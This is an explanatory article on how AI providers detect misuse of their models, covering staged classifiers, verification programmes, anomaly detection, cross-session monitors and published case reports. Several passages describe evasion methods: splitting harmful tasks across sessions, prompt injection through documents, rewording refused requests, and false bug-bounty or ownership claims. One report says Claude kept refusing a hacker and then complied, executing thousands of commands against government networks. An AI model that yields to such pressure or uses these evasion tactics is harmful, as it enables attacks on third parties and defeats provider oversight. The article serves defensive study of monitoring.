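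OpenAI also screens in stages, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk content. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's activations and can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful.

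The same document gives results from SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation that tested the biology safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused more of the innocent requests, allowing 95.3% of them, down from 99%.

### When innocent and malicious requests match

Suppose a user asks for a script that checks which connections a firewall allows. An administrator would run it on the company's firewall to find mistakes, and an intruder would run it on a stranger's firewall to find a way in. Both could send the same request and receive the same code, because only the firewall's address differs and the user can add that later on their own computer.

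Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a request can reveal. It is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the request = odds before the request × likelihood ratio

The odds are the number of malicious users divided by the number of innocent ones. The *likelihood ratio* is how common the request is among malicious users divided by how common it is among innocent users. If the request is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the request provides no evidence about intent.

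Suppose a service has one malicious user for every 1,000 innocent ones, and it receives a request that is three times as common among malicious users as among innocent ones. The odds that the sender is malicious triple to 3 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.3%. The request is grounds for some suspicion, but the sender is almost certainly innocent. To make malice as likely as innocence, the request would have to be 1,000 times as common among malicious users. An openly stated plan to kill people might be evidence that strong, but a careful attacker would leave it out.

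A better classifier cannot remove this limit. It may estimate the likelihood ratio more accurately, but if the true ratio is 3, a perfect estimate is also 3. To learn more about the user's intent, the provider needs evidence from outside the request.

### Which context changes the odds

Some of that evidence may come from the rest of the conversation. OpenAI tests its models on self-harm and violence with conversations in which typically no single message reveals a harmful purpose, but the whole conversation can. A large task also tends to reveal more than a small one, since it is easier to guess the purpose of a complete program than of one function in it. But a user who wants to hide the purpose can split the work across several sessions.

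Other evidence concerns the user and the work. Its value depends heavily on how easily a malicious user could invent it.

| Context | What it suggests if true | How much a user can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The request has an innocent explanation | All of it |
| Verified role | The request is normal for this person's job | Little, though someone may borrow an account or abuse a real job |
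| Authorisation | The owner of a system has agreed to a test | All of it if the user merely types it, very little if the owner confirms it |
| Target | The user is working on their own system | A name or address can be false, but proof of control is hard to fake |

The same formula covers these clues. Suppose half of the innocent people who ask for an exploit say they are testing their own network, and half of the malicious ones say so too. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1,000. If providers start to give better answers to people who say this, malicious users will have a reason to say it, while many innocent people will not know that it helps, so the statement could become a weak sign of guilt.

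Verified context can be much stronger evidence. If half of innocent people could pass a check of their role but only one in 20 malicious people could, passing would have a ratio of one tenth and would lower the odds of malice from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 10,000. A provider can multiply by the ratios for further clues, but it must not count the same fact twice. For example, a job title and a letter from the employer may both rest on the employer's word.

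Anthropic applies similar reasoning to evidence for its Cyber Verification Program. It prefers links to public registries and certification directories, where its staff can check a claim independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough. Company and government testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is stronger evidence than a sentence in a prompt, but it describes how the team generally works and does not show that anyone approved the test behind a particular request.

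The programme also requires further approval when an organisation does work for customers rather than on its own systems. The text of a request may not show which kind of work it is for. In principle, a provider could ask users to prove that they control the target. Anthropic already uses a similar check for another purpose. Customers who reach Claude through some cloud companies must run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account. A check like this would suit a company testing its own servers, but would be awkward for an independent researcher who has permission to look for flaws in other people's software.

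Verifying a user's role can change what they receive within days. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a security researcher's surprise when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocked a request as "violative cyber content". The error message linked to a verification programme, and the researcher had approval for dual-use work a few days after registering.

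Context can also count against a user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary, under which the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests. OpenAI applies this boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so the model can answer a request from one account and refuse an identical request from another.

### Judging what the user obtains

Since purpose is so hard to establish, a provider could ignore it and judge how dangerous the help would be. The provider can read the answer, and a cover story doesn't change what the answer enables someone to do. The provider can also refuse help that is too dangerous to give anyone without accusing the person who asked of bad intent.

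In the earlier example, refusing everyone protects against three malicious users and disappoints 1,000 innocent ones. If refusal reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when one malicious success would do more than about 333 times as much harm as refusing one innocent user. A simple firewall script probably falls well below that threshold. Help with a pandemic virus is far above it, which is a good reason to restrict such help even though nearly everyone who asks about viruses means well.

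Refusal prevents little, however, if the user can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic therefore considers *uplift*, which is how much an answer adds to what someone can already do with existing tools. It wanted Fable 5 to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, but allow the discovery of simpler ones. Its example was Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell then would have given attackers something valuable, but one that finds it today gives them nothing because every scanner can detect it.

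Anthropic was able to apply this test to the method that Amazon's researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Bypassing the safeguard had therefore given the researchers little uplift. Anthropic later allowed all users of Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, although that model's classifiers remained stricter than those on Opus 5.

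Judging by uplift has two practical difficulties. The standard changes whenever another company releases a better model, so the provider has to keep testing what its competitors' models can do. The benefit also depends on who receives the answer, because instructions that greatly extend what a beginner can do may save an expert only an afternoon.

The more basic objection is that the same answer can be equally useful to a defender and an attacker. A defender may need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is real and how urgently to repair it, and an attacker needs the same exploit to break in. Defenders regularly use even some of the techniques on Anthropic's prohibited list, such as ways of avoiding detection. Anthropic says that whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and who authorised it.

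OpenAI's figures show how much defenders lose when a provider restricts a capability for everyone. In OpenAI's tests before the September 2026 release, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code that proves a flaw is exploitable, but 92% with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders. The code was equally dangerous in both tests, so the difference came entirely from what OpenAI assumed about the user.

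Biology has the same problem. Anthropic notes that scientists must grow a live pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A rule based on danger alone would obstruct this work as well as weapons research. Anthropic has therefore introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to some of its models with looser biology safeguards. If the vaccine laboratory's staff qualify, the technician probably will too.

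## What can be detected across many requests?

Once the laboratory's staff have approval, the technician can work towards a dangerous virus by asking questions that colleagues also ask. No single request needs to stand out, but a provider that keeps a history of the account can examine the requests together and may find that the combination is unusual.

A provider might learn much more from many requests than from one. In the earlier example, one request tripled the odds of malice to 3 to 1,000. By Bayes' rule, six such requests would raise the odds to 729 to 1,000, a probability of about 42%, if each were independent evidence. But requests from one person are rarely independent. A virologist who asks one question about viral proteins will probably ask five more, so the later ones add little evidence. The provider learns most from combinations of requests that innocent people seldom need.

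### Patterns that no single request contains

Someone who rewords a refused request forty times in an evening is probably looking for a version that the model will answer, which a single refusal would not show. Innocent people also reword their requests, especially when a cautious classifier has wrongly blocked them, so the monitor has to consider what they were asking for as well as how often they tried.

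Other patterns appear only when the provider compares accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt was an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support conclusions with transparent reasoning. Any customer might write that, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reported the largest case,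 in which Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts to Alibaba.

A provider links accounts by looking for things they have in common. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, and their traffic followed identical patterns with coordinated timing. IP addresses (which identify a device's connection to the internet) and the technical details attached to each request can also connect accounts. Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation. Everyone in an office may use the same IP address, and one company card may pay for all their accounts. Several matching signals are better evidence than one, but colleagues in the same office could easily match on network, card and working hours.

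Resellers make it harder to link requests to the people behind them. One network that resold access to Claude managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong to the same organisation and which requests within an account come from different people.

A harmful project can also be divided into parts that look harmless separately. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks, producing a phishing kit and producing instructions for an incendiary device. They counted an attempt as successful if it obtained at least half the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in a single prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Fewer of the failures were refusals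 when the model could not see the other parts. Dividing the task made little difference with two of the nine models.

A provider can find patterns across requests only in records it has kept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day data retention it introduced with Fable 5. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta of an alternative that leaves the data in the customer's cloud. Even 30 days may be too short to detect a project that lasts several months.

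### How anomaly detection works

A provider can use anomaly detection without knowing in advance what the misuse will look like. A made-up account with just two measurements can illustrate the method.

1. The provider chooses *features*, the quantities it will measure. Here they are the number of requests the account sends in a day and the number that the model refuses.
2. It works out a *baseline* from past use. This account averages 40 requests a day with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 10. It averages one refusal a day, also with a standard deviation of 1.
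3. It calculates the *distance* between a new day and the baseline. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation puts the two features on the same scale.
4. It sets a *threshold* and flags any day that exceeds it. Here the threshold is 3.

The formula for this account is:

distance = √[((requests − 40) ÷ 10)² + ((refusals − 1) ÷ 1)²]

| Day | Requests | Refusals | Distance | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
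| Routine work | 45 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Repeated probing | 55 | 5 | 4.3 | Yes |
| First day of an innocent new project | 75 | 2 | 3.6 | Yes |
| One step in a patient harmful project | 42 | 1 | 0.2 | No |

The method catches the probing, but it also flags the new project, because the distance measures only how unusual the day was. People change what they do when they start a job, face a deadline or respond to an outbreak, and an outbreak could make a whole vaccine laboratory look abnormal at once. The method misses the patient user, whose day is even closer to the average than the routine day.

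Better features would help somewhat. A real monitor could record the subject and time of each request and the tools the agent used. It could also account for features that rise together, as the numbers of requests and refusals do on busy days, so that it does not count the same departure twice. But the technician's malicious work has the same subjects, tools and hours as the legitimate work.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of features. A monitor that compares people with their own past can detect a sudden change, but if someone was malicious from the first day, their baseline already includes the misuse. Comparing them with colleagues avoids this, provided that the colleagues do similar work. The provider also has to update the baseline, or the monitor will keep flagging people long after an innocent change of job. But updating also means that a gradual change towards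 misuse can become part of the baseline.

The main alternative to anomaly detection is to look for known patterns of misuse. A rule might flag any account that rewords a refused request more than 20 times in an hour. Such a rule doesn't flag innocent behaviour just because it is new, and it gives the reviewer a clear reason for the flag, which an anomaly score may not. But it detects only the patterns that somebody thought to describe. Neumann recommended using both methods in 1999, and Anthropic's defences against distillation also combine them. The company has classifiers for known signs, such as prompts designed to draw out the model's reasoning, and other systems that profile account behaviour.

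### Connecting one session with another

One way to find a divided project is to give a language model the user's entire history and ask whether anything looks wrong. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with reviewing each session separately. Both methods lost about half their recall when the test moved to attacks that only the combination of sessions would reveal. The histories fitted easily within what the model could read, so the difficulty was finding a few related messages among many ordinary ones. Recall held up only for a third method, which gave the same model just the 50 most suspicious fragments. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets and models from one company, and Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, a firm in this field.

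Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also found, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), that a selective memory helps. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random innocent one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

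The researchers then used the trained classifier to pick out up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from histories of 10 to 400. A second model judged the user from that selection. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model that presumably made better use of the context. But the false positive rate still rose considerably with every detector they tried when harmful requests were a small share of a user's traffic. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the requests to one person.

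### Listing what a user has obtained

A monitor that keeps only the most suspicious messages may discard an essential part of a well-divided project, because that part may not look suspicious until the user has obtained the others. Isak and Dressman designed Magnet to avoid this by recording what each session produced, whether or not it looked suspicious at the time.

Experts first list the components of each harm they want to detect. Phishing, for example, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the form. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the sessions, keeping a 1 wherever any session has one:

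| | Password form | Email template | Hosting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 (holiday plans) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined record | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The user now has two of the three components. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a chosen fraction of the components of any harm on the list, so a reviewer can see which components triggered the flag. It uses only the content of the answers, not the user's stated purpose.

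Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, comparing it with a detector that judged each session separately and another that compressed the history to its 20 most suspicious messages. All three used the same language model.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

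*F1* combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. The session-by-session detector had 96.2% precision but caught only 44.6% of the attacks (its recall), so its F1 is 61%, while the ordinary average would be about 70%.

The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases. If so, the session-by-session detector found 75 attacks, the compressed history found 121 and Magnet found 126, with between three and seven false alarms each. Giving the detector some memory of earlier sessions therefore helped it find many more attacks. Magnet found only five more attacks than the compressed history, a difference that could easily be chance. The compressed history also kept fewer than half as many items as the version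 Azarafrooz tested.

Magnet did handle repetition better than the compressed history. When Isak and Dressman filled the history with 25 copies of one session's messages, recall with the compressed history fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, since obtaining the same component again leaves its record unchanged. Adding innocent sessions had little effect on any of the detectors.

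The innocent cases in the main test were a mixture of public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so we can learn little from them about how Magnet would treat professionals whose ordinary work resembles part of an attack. A web developer might build login forms, email templates and hosting scripts for different clients in the same year, and these could accumulate in Magnet's record, which never shrinks. F1 also depends on the share of test cases that are attacks. That share was about half here, but real traffic is overwhelmingly innocent, so a much smaller share of Magnet's flags would be correct.

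Isak and Dressman studied only two harms and assumed that each attacker used one account. They suggest that payment details, device characteristics or IP addresses might connect several accounts, but they did not test this. They compare Magnet to software that looks for known signatures, because Magnet cannot find a harm that no expert has listed.

Magnet would be little help against the technician. Experts could list the steps in making a virus more dangerous, but a vaccine laboratory may take many of the same steps in legitimate research. A low threshold would flag most of the technician's colleagues, and a high one might not flag the technician until the work was nearly complete.

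### Flagging at the right moment

That delay matters when an agent is carrying out the work, because the agent can send stolen data or damage a system before anyone reads the flag. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore measured when monitors raised the alarm as well as whether they did. They define a monitor by which part of the transcript it receives, when it gives a judgement, and how it scores what it receives. One of their monitors, for example, receives only the agent's latest message and rates how suspicious it is from 1 to 10.

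Their test has about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests within one conversation, which should be easier to detect than the same requests in separate sessions. In others, the agent reads harmful instructions planted in an email or other material, an attack called *prompt injection*. The test also includes innocent transcripts and some in which the agent refuses a harmful request.

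Each harmful transcript has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It later uses the passwords that people send back, and at message 68 it emails stolen financial data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

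Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of innocent transcripts. The table gives results for four of them, all using the model Gemma 4. The first three columns of figures cover divided requests, and the last covers planted instructions.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the window | First flag in the window, threshold set in advance | Planted instructions: first flag in the window |
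|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 62.4% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, in the light of the conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out of the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 90.0% |

Most of these monitors were good at separating harmful transcripts from innocent ones. The monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on divided requests, but its first flag usually came at the wrong time. The AUC is calculated from each transcript's highest score, while the timing depends on the first score to cross the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 7 and the draft email in a harmful transcript scores 8, the monitor flags the transcript at the email, even if the score later reaches 10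 when the agent steals the data.

The third column is a better guide to real use than the second. For the second, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test transcripts, but a provider has to set its threshold beforehand. When the researchers did the same, using separate innocent transcripts, the timing usually got worse, and the simplest monitor did better than the one that judged the latest action in context. Another model, Qwen3.6, had somewhat better timing, but its best monitor still scored only 39.5% under this stricter procedure.

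Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. With its threshold set in advance, the monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged 89% of harmful transcripts too early and 1% too late. This was partly because it also scored the user's messages, so it often flagged a harmful request one message before the agent agreed to it. Counting only the scores on the agent's messages raised the 16.6% figure in the table to 41.0%.

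They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target. Two were for steps that were already harmful, where the label was probably late, and only one was a plain mistake. Since an early flag can still prevent the harm, these results understate how useful the monitors might be. The damage from an early flag depends on what happens next. Watching the account more closely does little harm to an innocent user, but closing it would punish someone who had only done things that innocent people also do.

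When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts with most models, because of the preparation before the refusal. The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged at least 82% with nine models. It often scored the refusal itself as highly suspicious, apparently because the agent had named the harm it was refusing to help with. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider watching the user might disagree, since the person who made the request still has an account and can try again.

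One Gemma model wrote the agents' side of the transcripts and simulated their tools, and AI models labelled where the harm began in the divided tasks. When a model from a second company labelled 40 of the transcripts, its starting point matched the original exactly in 27. Some flags may therefore seem badly timed because the labels are doubtful, although extending the window four messages earlier raised the timing scores of five monitors by only 14 to 27 percentage points.

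### Who caused the pattern?

A correct and timely flag can still lead the provider to blame the wrong party. The harmful instruction may have come from the account's owner, a thief who has the owner's password, or a stranger who planted it in a document. The agent may also have acted destructively without any instruction. The provider has to compare the evidence for each explanation.

| Possible cause | Where the harm first appears | Supporting evidence | What could mislead an investigator |
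|---|---|---|---|
| The account's owner | The user's messages | Usual device and network, continuity with earlier work | An intruder may control the owner's computer |
| A thief | The user's messages | New device or location, sudden change of subject, denial by the owner | The owner may be travelling, or lying |
| Planted instructions | A document, web page or tool result | The agent starts an unrelated task just after reading it | The user may have written the document |
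| The agent itself | The agent's reasoning or actions | No matching instruction anywhere, same behaviour when repeated | The records may be incomplete |

Anomaly detection is most useful against theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. But a thief is unlikely to know the owner's habits well enough to copy them, so the account's behaviour may change abruptly. The change could be especially clear when the key belongs to a company's software, which tends to send similar requests from the same servers every day. The provider can then contact the owner through a channel the thief does not control, though an owner who misused the account also has reason to blame a thief.

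To recognise planted instructions, the provider needs to know where each piece of text came from. The wording is a poor guide, because the planted messages in the test by Pramod and colleagues were written as if they came from the user. The innocent transcripts contained the same messages, but the agent ignored them. A monitor that assessed the purpose of the conversation could hardly distinguish the two kinds of transcript (AUC 0.52), while one that assessed the agent's latest action in context scored 0.985. An investigator could use the second kind of monitor to find the harmful action, then trace the instruction back through the record to a user's message or a document.

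That trail can break between sessions. Azarafrooz describes how an agent may summarise sensitive material in one session and use the summary in another, with nothing left to connect it to its source. A planted instruction could lose its origin in the same way. A provider could reduce this problem by making its agents record the source of any text they save.

If neither the user nor any document asked for the harmful action, the agent itself is the most likely source. Engineers can repeat the task in an isolated environment, with the same instructions and files, and see whether the agent does it again. A repeat would be strong evidence that the agent was the source, but a single run without the harmful action would not rule it out, because models can respond differently to the same input. Responsibility may also be shared, as when a user orders an agent to finish a job by any means and the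 agent chooses a harmful one.

Evidence from outside the conversations can resolve some of these doubts. Anthropic attributed one distillation campaign to Moonshot after matching technical details in the requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It compared the timing of another campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their services. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and the companies it named are its competitors.

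In the technician's case, the laboratory has the outside evidence. If the technician said a thief had sent the requests, the provider could check whether they came from the usual computer, and the laboratory could check whether the technician was at work that day. Together they might prove who typed the requests, but the technician could still claim that the requests were for the vaccine.

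## What has monitoring caught, and what does it miss?

Providers publish reports on some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development. The cases help show how an investigation starts and what happens after a ban, but they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

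### How three operations came to light

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research can help people develop vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

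The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of their requests, and it used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and governments what it had found. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through accounts under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developer had presented the code for redirecting biology requests as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic does not say how long the platform had existed before May or claim that the scientists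 meant harm.

In the second operation, a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency apparently took whichever side its clients paid for. The sites looked independent, but on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. They also shared hosting, which let investigators trace them to one Claude account. Anthropic banned the account and its organisation. The threat report covers operations that Anthropic shut down from December onwards, so the account seems to have stayed open for at least eleven weeks after those articles appeared. Anthropic still counts this as an early disruption because the sites had attracted few real readers.

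In the third case, one French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacker used stolen API keys for a month, mixing their own requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. It does not say which signal exposed the campaign. By the time Anthropic acted, the hacker had combined the stolen data with older leaks and published a service for looking up a political movement's associates by name, and a ban could not undo that.

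Anthropic found seven of the report's nine propaganda operations through its own detection and investigations, and learned of the other two from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, reported one in the Central African Republic. OpenAI reported the other after noticing what looked like a repeat offender on its own service. Its tip led Anthropic to someone producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. The same person used the same method to advertise shops, so the account could easily have passed for a marketing agency's.

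Some misuse was hard to recognise from the conversations alone. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, because the payments and the promise that users were meeting real people appeared elsewhere in the apps.

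### What a year of banned accounts shows

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some of the accounts and human investigators had found others. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify and matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

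They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential effects.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, which means getting from one part of a compromised network to another. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

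The number of techniques a user tried was a weak guide to how dangerous that user was. The median user tried 16. A spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users tried more than 30. The spies stood out because they had built a system in which an AI agent carried out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked them alongside medium-risk users.

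The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In principle, better detection could explain all of it. Suppose 400 higher-risk and 400 low-risk attackers use a service in each period, and the monitor always catches half of the low-risk ones. If it catches a quarter of the higher-risk attackers in the first period and 65% in the second, their share of the bans rises from 33% to 57%, even though the attackers haven't changed. Part of the risk score also comes from Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so updating them could change the scores.

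### The accounts that copied Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic exposed campaigns by three Chinese companies to copy Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns show that banning a large number of accounts may achieve little. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and could watch the campaign adapt. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

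OpenAI reported a similar problem that month. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

Public exposure did not end the copying. The table compares Anthropic's February figures with those in its September report.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
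|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not among the companies named | Over 151 million from May to July |

The later figures may be higher partly because Anthropic had become better at finding this traffic. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all the accounts together.

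### A breach that outsiders found first

In February 2026, the Israeli security startup Gambit Security announced that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Gambit's researchers discovered the attack while trying new ways of observing hackers online, when they found long, publicly readable conversations between the attacker and Claude (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026). By Gambit's account, the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* later reported that a small group had attacked nine agencies over two and a half months. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

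The attacker claimed to be looking for flaws to earn a *bug bounty*, a reward that organisations offer to people who report such flaws. When the attacker wanted to delete logs, Claude replied that this was suspicious because an honest tester would need to document the work. It refused some requests even after the attack had begun, but the attacker kept trying until it complied. Claude then executed thousands of commands on government networks.

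It is less clear what Anthropic's monitor had noticed. A company representative told Claims Journal that Anthropic had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, but the statement included no mention of an earlier flag. Claude's own suspicions did not stop the theft, and neither did any flag the monitor may have raised.

OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to misuse its models, that its tools had refused them and that it had banned the accounts. Gambit said ChatGPT had given advice on moving through the networks and on the chance of detection. Both statements may be true, because OpenAI could report only the attempts it had identified. The monitor may have missed requests that looked innocent enough for ChatGPT to answer.

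The bans did not end AI-assisted attacks on Mexican organisations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a related campaign in which attackers broke into a transport organisation in April 2026 and still had active servers in June. The attackers used commercial AI models through an interface on one of their own servers. They failed to secure it, and outsiders again learned about the campaign from what the attackers had exposed.

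Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you’ve got this* draws on a larger collection of records that attackers left behind when using several companies' AI tools. It found that most of these users overcame a model's objections with simple claims, such as saying that they owned the target. One user, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions, got working tools for flooding websites with traffic before the model began to resist. The records show what the models did but not what the providers' monitoring detected, so they are better evidence of weak refusals than of monitoring failures.

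### Why the number of bans does not give recall

To calculate recall, a provider needs to know how much misuse it missed as well as how much it caught. A provider that catches 800 malicious users has a recall of 80% if there were 1,000 in total, but only 8% if there were 10,000. In either case, it could publish the same number of bans and equally impressive case studies.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of offenders. Three companies were behind the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February announcement. An honest business and a thief can also both send requests through the same stolen key. A provider that closed 99% of a company's fraudulent accounts might still leave it with enough access to continue.

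Providers publish only some of the cases they know about. Anthropic's September report covers the months of the Mexican breach but does not describe it. A provider may have good reasons to withhold a case, such as a continuing investigation, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer cases in which its safeguards worked. A provider that publishes more cases than another may have more misuse on its service, a better monitor or a more open policy.

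Outsiders find cases differently from providers. Gambit, Unit 42 and Cisco Talos found attackers who had left their records exposed, so their evidence comes disproportionately from careless people. An attacker who avoids both the provider's attention and a public mistake won't appear in either set of cases.

Even a correct ban may prevent little harm. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but the group had already test-fired a rocket and built a simulator that worked without Claude. The test appears to have failed. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The ban stopped further development with Claude, but the finished system runs on local models and still works.

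Anthropic tries to measure the effects of propaganda by rating each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to a single community on one platform, to six. However, a low rating does not show that the ban prevented a higher one. Most of the propaganda Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, and some of it might have failed without any intervention.

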